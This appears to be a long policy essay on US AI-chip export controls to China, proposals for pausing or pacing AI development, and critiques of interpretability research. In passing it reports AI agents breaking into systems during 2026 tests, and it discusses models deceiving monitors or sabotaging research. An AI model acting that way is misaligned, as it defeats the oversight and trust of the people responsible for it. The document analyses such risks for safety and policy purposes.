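To sell H200s, a company must show that American customers will not wait longer for theirs, that the buyer screens its own users, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. The government also takes a quarter of the revenue through a tariff, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

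Another condition is that a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. If Nvidia's American shipments of the H200 rise from two million to four million, the number it may ship to China rises from one million to two million. BIS said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap makes sense if the end is to stay ahead. It does much less for someone who fears that a Chinese developer will lose control of a powerful model, because that danger depends on how much computing power the developer has, regardless of how much Americans have.

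### Whether to sell the H200

Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration defends the sales by saying the H200 is generations behind the latest technology. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports Mast's reply that Nvidia's chips were so good that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if the company sold them freely. Both arguments are about staying ahead, and people with other ends would judge the same sale differently.

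| End | Sell the H200 to China? | Reason to change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit military use | Only to buyers without military ties | Checks on buyers turn out to work, or to fail |
| Gain time to make AI safe | No, if American developers will use the time | Safeguards are ready, or it becomes clear that nobody will slow down |
| Stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first | No | China stops being authoritarian |
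| Gain leverage for an agreement on AI | Only in return for limits that inspectors can verify | China accepts the limits |
| Spread American technology | Yes | Sales help Chinese rivals more than American companies |

Someone who wants to use chips as leverage should dislike both the current policy and a permanent ban. The current policy sells China chips that might have been traded for a promise, while a permanent ban would leave Beijing no way to earn access to them. But someone who mainly fears Chinese power might reject a good safety agreement because it would give China the chips.

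Amodei's proposal combines these two ends. He wants democracies to share chips with one another, deny them to everyone else, and make membership so attractive that ideally the whole world joins. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Beijing might agree to limit dangerous AI in exchange for chips but still refuse to change how it governs. If so, Amodei would have to decide whether he wants the agreement or the political change more. He is clearer about the commercial aim. He thinks AI is too important to treat as an instrument of a trade policy meant to spread American technology around the world.

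In November 2026, Mast published the government's licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If each approved chip were only as fast as Nvidia's older A100, together they would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in ten weeks at full speed, 17 times the compute threshold in California's law. BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the original purpose of limiting military use. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed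 his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

However, the approved chips did not reach Chinese data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records, which run to May, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the chips were still not moving in September. This may be partly because Beijing did not want them. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that the White House adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200. The number of chips approved or refused is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China gains or loses.

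### How large the lead is, and why

Anthropic's comparison of hacking skills gives a rough idea of the gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos by October 2026, which put China about eight months behind what Anthropic had built and four months behind what the public could use. The comparison covers one skill and reflects one company's judgement, so the gap may be wider or narrower in other areas.

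A lead of several months is far smaller than the one Amodei describes when he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. It could matter a great deal if AI begins to improve very quickly, but it would leave little time to solve a difficult research problem.

Amodei calls the controls "a major contributor" to the American lead. This is plausible because training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. But he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and American companies were already ahead before October 2022. The controls have also had large gaps. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had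 bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres, and BIS did not restrict this until November. The small gap in capability therefore doesn't show what strict controls would have achieved.

Chinese companies may also keep up through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. This saves them from repeating all the work, so they need fewer chips to stay close behind. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos four months after the public release, as one would expect whether its developer had copied an American model or was a capable company making its own progress. The safeguards on Anthropic's public model should have made hacking skill harder to copy directly, though. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what GLM-5.3's developer trained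 it on and how much computing power it used.

Tighter chip controls should widen the American lead if Chinese developers rely mainly on computing power. If they rely mainly on copying American models, restricting access to those models would help more, and racing ahead would do little to lengthen the lead because each new release would give them something better to copy.

### Who used the time

Export controls give American developers time only in the sense that the developers could slow down without China overtaking them. For the most part, they have not. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its six-week training delay were partial exceptions, but the company kept improving its AI throughout.

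In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Amodei and Pachocki were among them, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The first chip controls were nearly four years old by then. If the purpose of the lead was to allow a careful slowdown, one would expect somebody to have spent part of those years building the tools for it. Researchers did make progress on other safety problems over the same period, but it is unclear how much the lead contributed, since they would presumably have worked on those problems anyway.

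The government has occasionally slowed American companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These interventions held back products more than research, and Nolan describes them as following few rules. BIS's January rule imposes conditions on chip sellers and their Chinese customers but none on the American developers whose lead it protects.

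One reason given for not slowing American AI development is that China would benefit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If America paused, Chinese companies could keep closing the gap by copying, but they would need their own discoveries to get ahead. The more China depends on American models, the less of its lead America would lose by pausing, and the weaker this excuse for not using the lead becomes.

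### Whether a lead makes agreement harder

A lead can be valuable as insurance before anyone uses it. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so binding rules might have missed them. If China had been level with America when the evidence arrived, each might have felt unable to wait for the other. The controls are also easier to reverse than the sales, because BIS can approve a licence next year that it refuses today, but it can hardly recall a million chips. This is a strong case for refusing sales while the ends are still in dispute, but it depends on somebody eventually being willing to use the lead, and supporters of the controls have mostly not said when that would be.

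The main drawback of the controls is that they may give China a reason to distrust an American proposal to slow down. China could reasonably suspect that a country that talks of superiority wants an agreement to make its lead permanent. It could then work harder on its own chips, which would leave America with less to offer.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone uses the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 90% if the two countries agree to slow down and 65% if they don't. If a is the chance of an agreement, then:

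chance of avoiding catastrophe = (a × 90%) + ((1 − a) × 65%)

Suppose that a, the chance of an agreement, is 30% without export controls, which gives 72.5%. If controls produce a lead, and American developers use it for safety work that raises the 65% to 70%, the controls are worth having unless they cut the chance of an agreement below 12.5%. But if the developers never use the lead, the 65% doesn't change, and any fall in the chance of an agreement makes the controls harmful. If Beijing wants the chips enough that the controls make an agreement more likely, they help whether or not the developers use the lead.

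Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Talks on AI guardrails in May produced no signed agreement. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The November restrictions came only days before another summit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but China said both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called the summit the leaders' friendliest meeting of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete with China.

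The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. It is much less clear that they would allow an agreement with verified limits, which would require each country to give up something it values. Mast considers it nonsensical to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage", which leaves nothing to trade. He is not confusing means with ends, because he wants to win. A safety advocate who adopts the same position has a problem, because the lead can provide time for safety work or help secure an agreement only if America is willing to give up some of it.

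## Pausing and pacing AI development

A country or company willing to give up some of its lead still has to decide what to use the time for. Supporters of slower AI development have given very different answers. Some want a pause, in which developers stop training more powerful models for months or decades. Others want pacing, or deliberately controlling how fast AI becomes more capable, without necessarily stopping. In both cases delay is mostly a means. If nobody uses the extra time, people gain some more years of ordinary life, but the danger is just as great when it arrives.

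### What the time is for and when it ends

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. More than 30,000 people signed, but the letter "failed to secure a hiatus", according to The Guardian (2023). Max Tegmark, who organised it, told the newspaper that he had not expected the companies to stop. Most later proposals set a condition for ending the pause instead of a six-month period.

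| Proposal | What would stop | What the time is for | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Writing shared safety rules | After at least six months |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general models | Learning to build them safely | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
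| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Solving alignment and preparing institutions | When governments judge that a list of conditions holds |
| Plan A, 2026 | All new training at first, then only rapid progress | Agreeing on rules, then safety research | Training resumes under the rules, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Building the tools for a slowdown | Not stated |

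Ending a pause when a condition is met, rather than on a set date, ties it to its purpose. Under the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, companies could have waited, written no rules and then resumed development. But someone has to judge whether a condition has been met, and they may never be satisfied.

According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people endorsed the 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute also organised. Both of its conditions for lifting the ban concern what people believe. The requirement for public support protects something other than survival, because the ban could continue after researchers found a safe method if most people still did not want superintelligence. The signatories did not say who should look for such a method, so a ban on these terms could last forever because nobody did the research. Some supporters of PauseAI, an international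 protest movement, accept a permanent ban as a possible outcome. If nobody can show in advance that the next model is safe, they would rather nobody built superintelligence.

MIRI's staff have written a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

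The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, to keep efficiency gains from undermining its compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single A100 chip could perform in 15 hours at full speed.

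Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the ban. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in their field, and experts would need to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add other conditions, such as a way to deal with mass unemployment. The agreement might last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and they note that governments could end a long pause early.

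During the ban, researchers could build the required record of success only on models no more powerful than those that already exist. But Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced AI, where people could not recover from a failure. Success on weaker models would therefore be incomplete evidence, and the monitored project would have to begin without knowing whether the methods still worked on more advanced AI.

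The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. Their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, so that society would have "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar purpose after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident he said had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying society may need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

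The employees asked only for a way to slow or pause AI development, so they did not need to specify what would end a pause. But they also left open when one should begin. Soares objected that security and oversight would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. The vague wording made the coalition larger, but it also let people sign who disagree about what the extra time is for.

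### Slowing down or stopping completely

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* sets out the steps. Countries declare their computing power and pause all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under Total Research Transparency, a regime in which frontier companies publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights private. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers rather than let its rival seize them.

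The complete pause ends as soon as the rules are ready. The slower progress that follows is meant to let both countries "develop confidence in the safety of their systems", in the words of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, without either fearing that the other is cutting corners. Plan A is also a means of keeping power dispersed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists among its principles that several companies in several countries should reach similar levels of capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead.

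The Plan A scenario compares its approach with "Plan S", its name for a long and complete halt such as MIRI's. According to passages quoted in the summary, Plan S is better if the agreement is likely to last and more capable models would not help much with safety research. Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and studying more capable models is both useful and safe. The scenario favours Plan A on the grounds that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade and start another race.

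An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting 25. Under Plan A, researchers would work with more capable models in the years when the agreement was most likely to hold. But if the agreement collapsed, Plan A would leave the world with stronger models and more data centres than Plan S would, unless the countries really did destroy them.

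Readers who wanted a longer pause had to explain what they would do with it. One commenter on the announcement proposed using the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that they were more likely to solve alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that a large increase across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster. Arguments like this are useful because they connect the length of a pause to its purpose. For example, a ten-year pause would be too short for a plan that depends on a generation of more intelligent children growing up.

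Another commenter on the same page thinks present methods are almost certain to end in extinction. He wants to delay superintelligence so that someone has time to "come up with some miracle", and admits he cannot guess what it would be. If he is right about the odds, even a slim hope is worth waiting for. But the same argument would justify a delay of any length, and no event could show that the strategy was failing.

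### Stopping first and planning later

In 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, Karnofsky described a clear condition for ending a pause. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI, including the chips and algorithms behind it. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance some distance with a negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new pause would begin before anyone went further. He thought this sequence of pauses and small steps might take decades.

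He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause in the world as it was, because the campaigners might get only part of what they wanted. A government might ban large training runs, for example, but let companies keep improving their algorithms and buying chips. When the ban ended, companies could use the better algorithms and extra chips all at once, and AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused.

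Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, had the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research that scientists began in 1974. But Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its nuclear plants. Barnett expected AI to follow the German pattern because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded proof of safety before lifting the pause, developers might be unable to supply it for decades. As computing became cheaper, enforcing the ban could eventually require a global police state.

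A pause can become permanent without being a mistake. Barnett also mentions the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and few people now want to resume those tests. A permanent AI pause would be a mistake if governments kept the ban after the evidence of safety became good enough, whether out of habit or because nobody had the job of lifting it. Barnett's argument is therefore a strong reason to avoid demanding absolute proof of safety, and to decide in advance who may end the pause and on what evidence.

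The computer scientist David Krueger thinks people should stop AI development without waiting for agreement on what comes next. If your house is on fire, he argues, you put out the fire before you decide whether to go on living there or use the stove again. He thinks people with very different hopes for AI can agree to stop it, and he wants everyone to have a say in what follows. His suggestions for the pause include better ways of making collective decisions and a right to appeal to a human against an important decision by a machine.

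Grace complained in 2022 that many people who expected AI to destroy the world planned to build a safer AI first, and dismissed without much thought the alternative of slowing everyone down. If people reject a pause because no one has a complete plan for it, they may never develop one.

*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would ask any politician with an AI policy for "a vision for where all of this ends up". It is reasonable to ask for one when the measure is as drastic as a worldwide halt, but applying that standard strictly to every AI policy would rule out a good deal of useful legislation.

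In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, offers a distinction to help sort out the disagreement. He calls halting all further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Green-lighting is harder to arrange because an international body would have to evaluate new models, and countries might need to share secret algorithms with it. This makes it tempting to agree on a halt now and leave the rest for later. But research on algorithms is difficult to monitor, so some progress may continue despite a halt, and Carlsmith warns that questions about how to proceed could then become urgent quickly.

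Krueger's comparison of a pause to putting out a fire is weakest here, because a fire that is out usually stays out, but companies and governments would have reasons to restart AI development from the first day of a pause. His order of pausing first and planning later makes sense for building a coalition, since few people would join one that had to agree on the whole future of AI. The people who draft the treaty should be more demanding. They could at least decide who will judge the evidence for a restart, even if they don't yet know what that evidence will be.

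Lifland proposes that the United States pause research on making AI more capable as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan is unusual because it includes a condition for ending the pause if negotiations fail, as well as one for if they succeed. The negotiators would have to work fast, because Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

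### Bostrom's model of when to launch

How long people should wait also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting is often fatal for people alive today, whereas most discussions of AI risk treat postponed benefits as its only downside. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may die before then.

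He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that safe superintelligence would cure ageing and disease, so that people would then live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 was greater than 40, which is true for any risk of killing everyone up to about 97%.

The acceptable risk is much lower if safety research can reduce it over time. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

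best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 0.025) and m₁ after it (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and:

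best wait ≈ (1 ÷ 0.105) × ln[0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243] ≈ 9.4 years

By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would make a safe launch about two percentage points more likely, but 2.5% of people would die before the launch, which cancels the gain.

In this model, the best length of a pause depends heavily on how quickly researchers reduce the risk. If they halved it every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3%. If they cut it by only 1% a year, or not at all, it would be better to launch at once, at a risk of 50%, because waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

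Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. The table applies his formula to people with different amounts of life left, with the same starting risk of 50% and the same yearly reduction of a tenth. The last row adapts the formula for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives to have a long future. It uses an invented figure of 0.1% for the yearly chance that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, cause extinction.

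| Whose welfare counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 4 months | 48% |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Someone with 60 years left | 12.7 years | 13% |
| All future generations | 38 years | 0.9% |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore want pauses that differ by decades. Bostrom has taken both sides of the question. In 2003 he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He does not retract that view in the new paper, which leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Barnett objects to a long pause partly because he doubts the assumptions that allow future people to outweigh everyone now alive.

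Bostrom also uses the model to consider when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He therefore favors a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then waiting a few months or years before releasing it widely.

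Scher and colleagues argue that people should stop well before then because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspections than controlling training. Bostrom's model leaves out the danger that an AGI might escape while researchers are studying it. This omission is serious because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. If the most productive time for safety research is also a dangerous one, the case for waiting until then is weaker than his figures imply.

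### Waiting periods and caps on research

Measures short of a pause can still slow AI down. In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human understanding, and he wants to prevent this. A government agency could extend the wait substantially, but otherwise the wait would end on a fixed day, regardless of what testers had found.

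The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay such rules would cause. Lifland reports the medians for two milestones.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because companies rely more on AI for research by then and lose more by waiting for each new model. The estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty. For the longer waiting period, the project also made the generous assumption that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If the rule applied only to major releases, a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

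*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure. An AI company could use no more than a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research, which includes training stronger models and running experiments to improve them. Companies would record and classify everything they do with their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After a reallocation, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

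They estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and say that governments should use the year to establish a more durable regime, such as Plan A or Plan S. The cap would end when that regime replaced it.

Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to say what counts as capabilities research, because much safety work also makes models more useful. A cap on the share of computing power a company can use for this research also becomes looser as the company grows. If a company doubled its computing power every year, then after two years 15% of it would equal 60% of what the company has now, which is almost as much as the company in the example uses for capabilities research today. The cap would still slow the company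 compared with having no cap, but regulators would have to keep tightening it to hold research steady. In a similar proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the shares accordingly.

### When days of delay become the score

Expressing these measures in days of delay makes them easy to compare. Readers can see that a 15% cap would slow AI far more than a two-week wait, and that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would hardly slow it at all. But the number of days leaves out what people do with the delay, so a campaign that judged itself by days alone could choose the wrong measure.

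Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A 60-day delay during which safety researchers reduce that chance at a rate of 10% a year would lower it by about 0.3 percentage points. A 14-day delay would lower it by 1.7 points if studying a powerful new model let them reduce it at a rate of 90% a year. The shorter delay would do five times as much good. These rates are invented, but the rapid progress Bostrom expects just after a new system appears would have the same effect.

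A rule can have benefits other than delay. Lifland and colleagues describe a waiting period of perhaps nine months, which would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. The audits Larsen and Dean propose would let rivals trust a company's claim that it was slowing down, even before any limit applied. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day trial partly as practice for longer waits.

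The delay gained from a pause can also be lost later, if AI development speeds up and catches up after the pause ends. Counting the days of delay on the date the pause ends would make it look like a complete success. Similarly, a 15% cap that moved most of the freed computing power to customers might raise a company's revenue, which it could spend on more chips once the cap was lifted.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a pause, limits on computing power and limits on using AI in research are "imperfect proxies for the actual goal", which is to lower the risk. They would prefer to regulate risk directly, with outside assessors and a rule such as less than 1% existential risk per month. Even that example is far from safe, because at 1% a month the expected time to catastrophe is 100 months, or about eight years. Convergence Analysis asked for hundreds or thousands of years. Westover's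 objection to safety cases also applies here, and a government that cannot measure risk convincingly may have to regulate something it can count, at least for a while.

Campaigners could make their estimates of delay more informative by stating what they expect to exist at the end of each delay, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour or a treaty with working inspections. Larsen and Dean come closest to doing so. They say that a year of delay that ended without a lasting regime would probably not have been enough.

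## Interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model computes. If it succeeds, a monitor that catches planted misbehaviour would be easier to build, because it could check those computations as well as what the model writes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, the science of "reading an AI's mind". Anyone who runs a model can see how active each of its simulated neurons is, but not what that activity means. Researchers try to reverse engineer the neurons, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

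The comparison comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help people explain safety problems in existing models, find new problems, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. The field therefore started with a safety purpose, and some of the harshest judgements of whether it kept to that purpose have come from its own researchers.

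### Twenty theories of impact

Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. In the fourteenth, he asked half-jokingly, "do we even need a theory of impact?", reasoning that understanding a black box would almost certainly help.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) rejected most of the hoped-for uses of interpretability. He taught AI safety courses and had come to regret steering many students towards the field. The table gives five of these uses with his objections.

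| Use | How it would make AI safer | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing before release | Developers inspect a trained model and release it only if they find no bad aims | Auditors already do this by questioning the model and watching what it does |
| Detecting deception | A tool finds signs of deception inside a model whose answers look honest | A model need not plan a deception until it has an opportunity |
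| Guiding training | Training penalises reasoning that a tool identifies as bad | The model may learn to reason in ways the tool cannot detect |
| Predicting future models | Researchers find laws that also hold for larger models | They mostly explain abilities that somebody has already noticed |
| Cooperation between rivals | Each developer can inspect the other's models | Work on governance is a more direct route |

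Charbel-Raphaël argued that for anything people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He particularly doubted that it would help with deception, the field's main motivation. The researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability tools, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model. Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached level two.

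He also criticized the plan to list every feature in a model (each internal pattern that stands for a concept) and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could help a model plan a shooting or spot a weapon in a photograph. The danger depends on how the model combines and uses its features, so an inspector with a complete list might still not know whether the model was safe. He worried too that understanding how models work would help companies build stronger ones, and that attractive diagrams would give people a false sense of control.

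If these objections are right, something other than usefulness must explain why the field was so popular. Charbel-Raphaël thought it was the appeal of the science. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were about interpretability, and one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. He had been drawn to the field himself because he wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning. This is good evidence about what attracts newcomers but weaker evidence about experienced researchers, and he was less confident that too many of them worked on interpretability.

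Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Another commenter complained that Charbel-Raphaël had asserted the value of his alternatives without arguing for it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a critique this broad has to prove that the research would not noticeably improve safety in nearly every plausible future.

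His preferred alternative, monitoring the reasoning that models write out, also looks weaker now. He concluded that interpretability was not urgent because he was confident that models would need to write out their reasoning for the foreseeable future. By December 2026, however, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

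### A simple probe against a sophisticated tool

From 2023 onwards, much of the field worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept a person can name. Training it means minimising:

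reconstruction error + λ × (number of dictionary entries used)

The first term measures how much of the original list the rewriting loses. The number λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. Researchers compared autoencoders by how much they lost and how short their descriptions were, since nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to check the dictionary against.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the tool on a safety task and published the results in March 2025. They wanted to detect when a user was asking Gemma 2, one of Google's models, for something harmful. The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

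score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A standard procedure fits the weights to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The team used about 4,000 such examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, and then tested both methods on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts with new jailbreaks. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters.

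The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. But classifiers that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples, and those that used about 20 fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new prompts.

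The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to see what information it had lost. Each score below is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The lower two rows are calculated from the drops that the team reported.

| What the linear probe read | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
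|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction by the original autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Reconstruction by an autoencoder given extra training on conversations | 0.998 | 0.960 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe using the raw activations misranked about one pair in a thousand, while the probe using the original reconstruction misranked about one in twenty. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for safety, and researchers could not have learned this from the reconstruction error alone.

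The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had already used it to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, and had corrected this flaw. Without the correction, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should do best on this task. But other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain over simple methods. The same researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a strong competing method, although "we really wanted SAEs to win". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they recovered only 9% of those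 features.

The experiment does not establish Charbel-Raphaël's general claim, because the method that performed best also uses the model's internals. A linear probe can detect harmful intent without anyone understanding how the model represents it. The experiment is evidence against translating the whole model into readable concepts first, at least with the tools of 2025.

### Google DeepMind changes course

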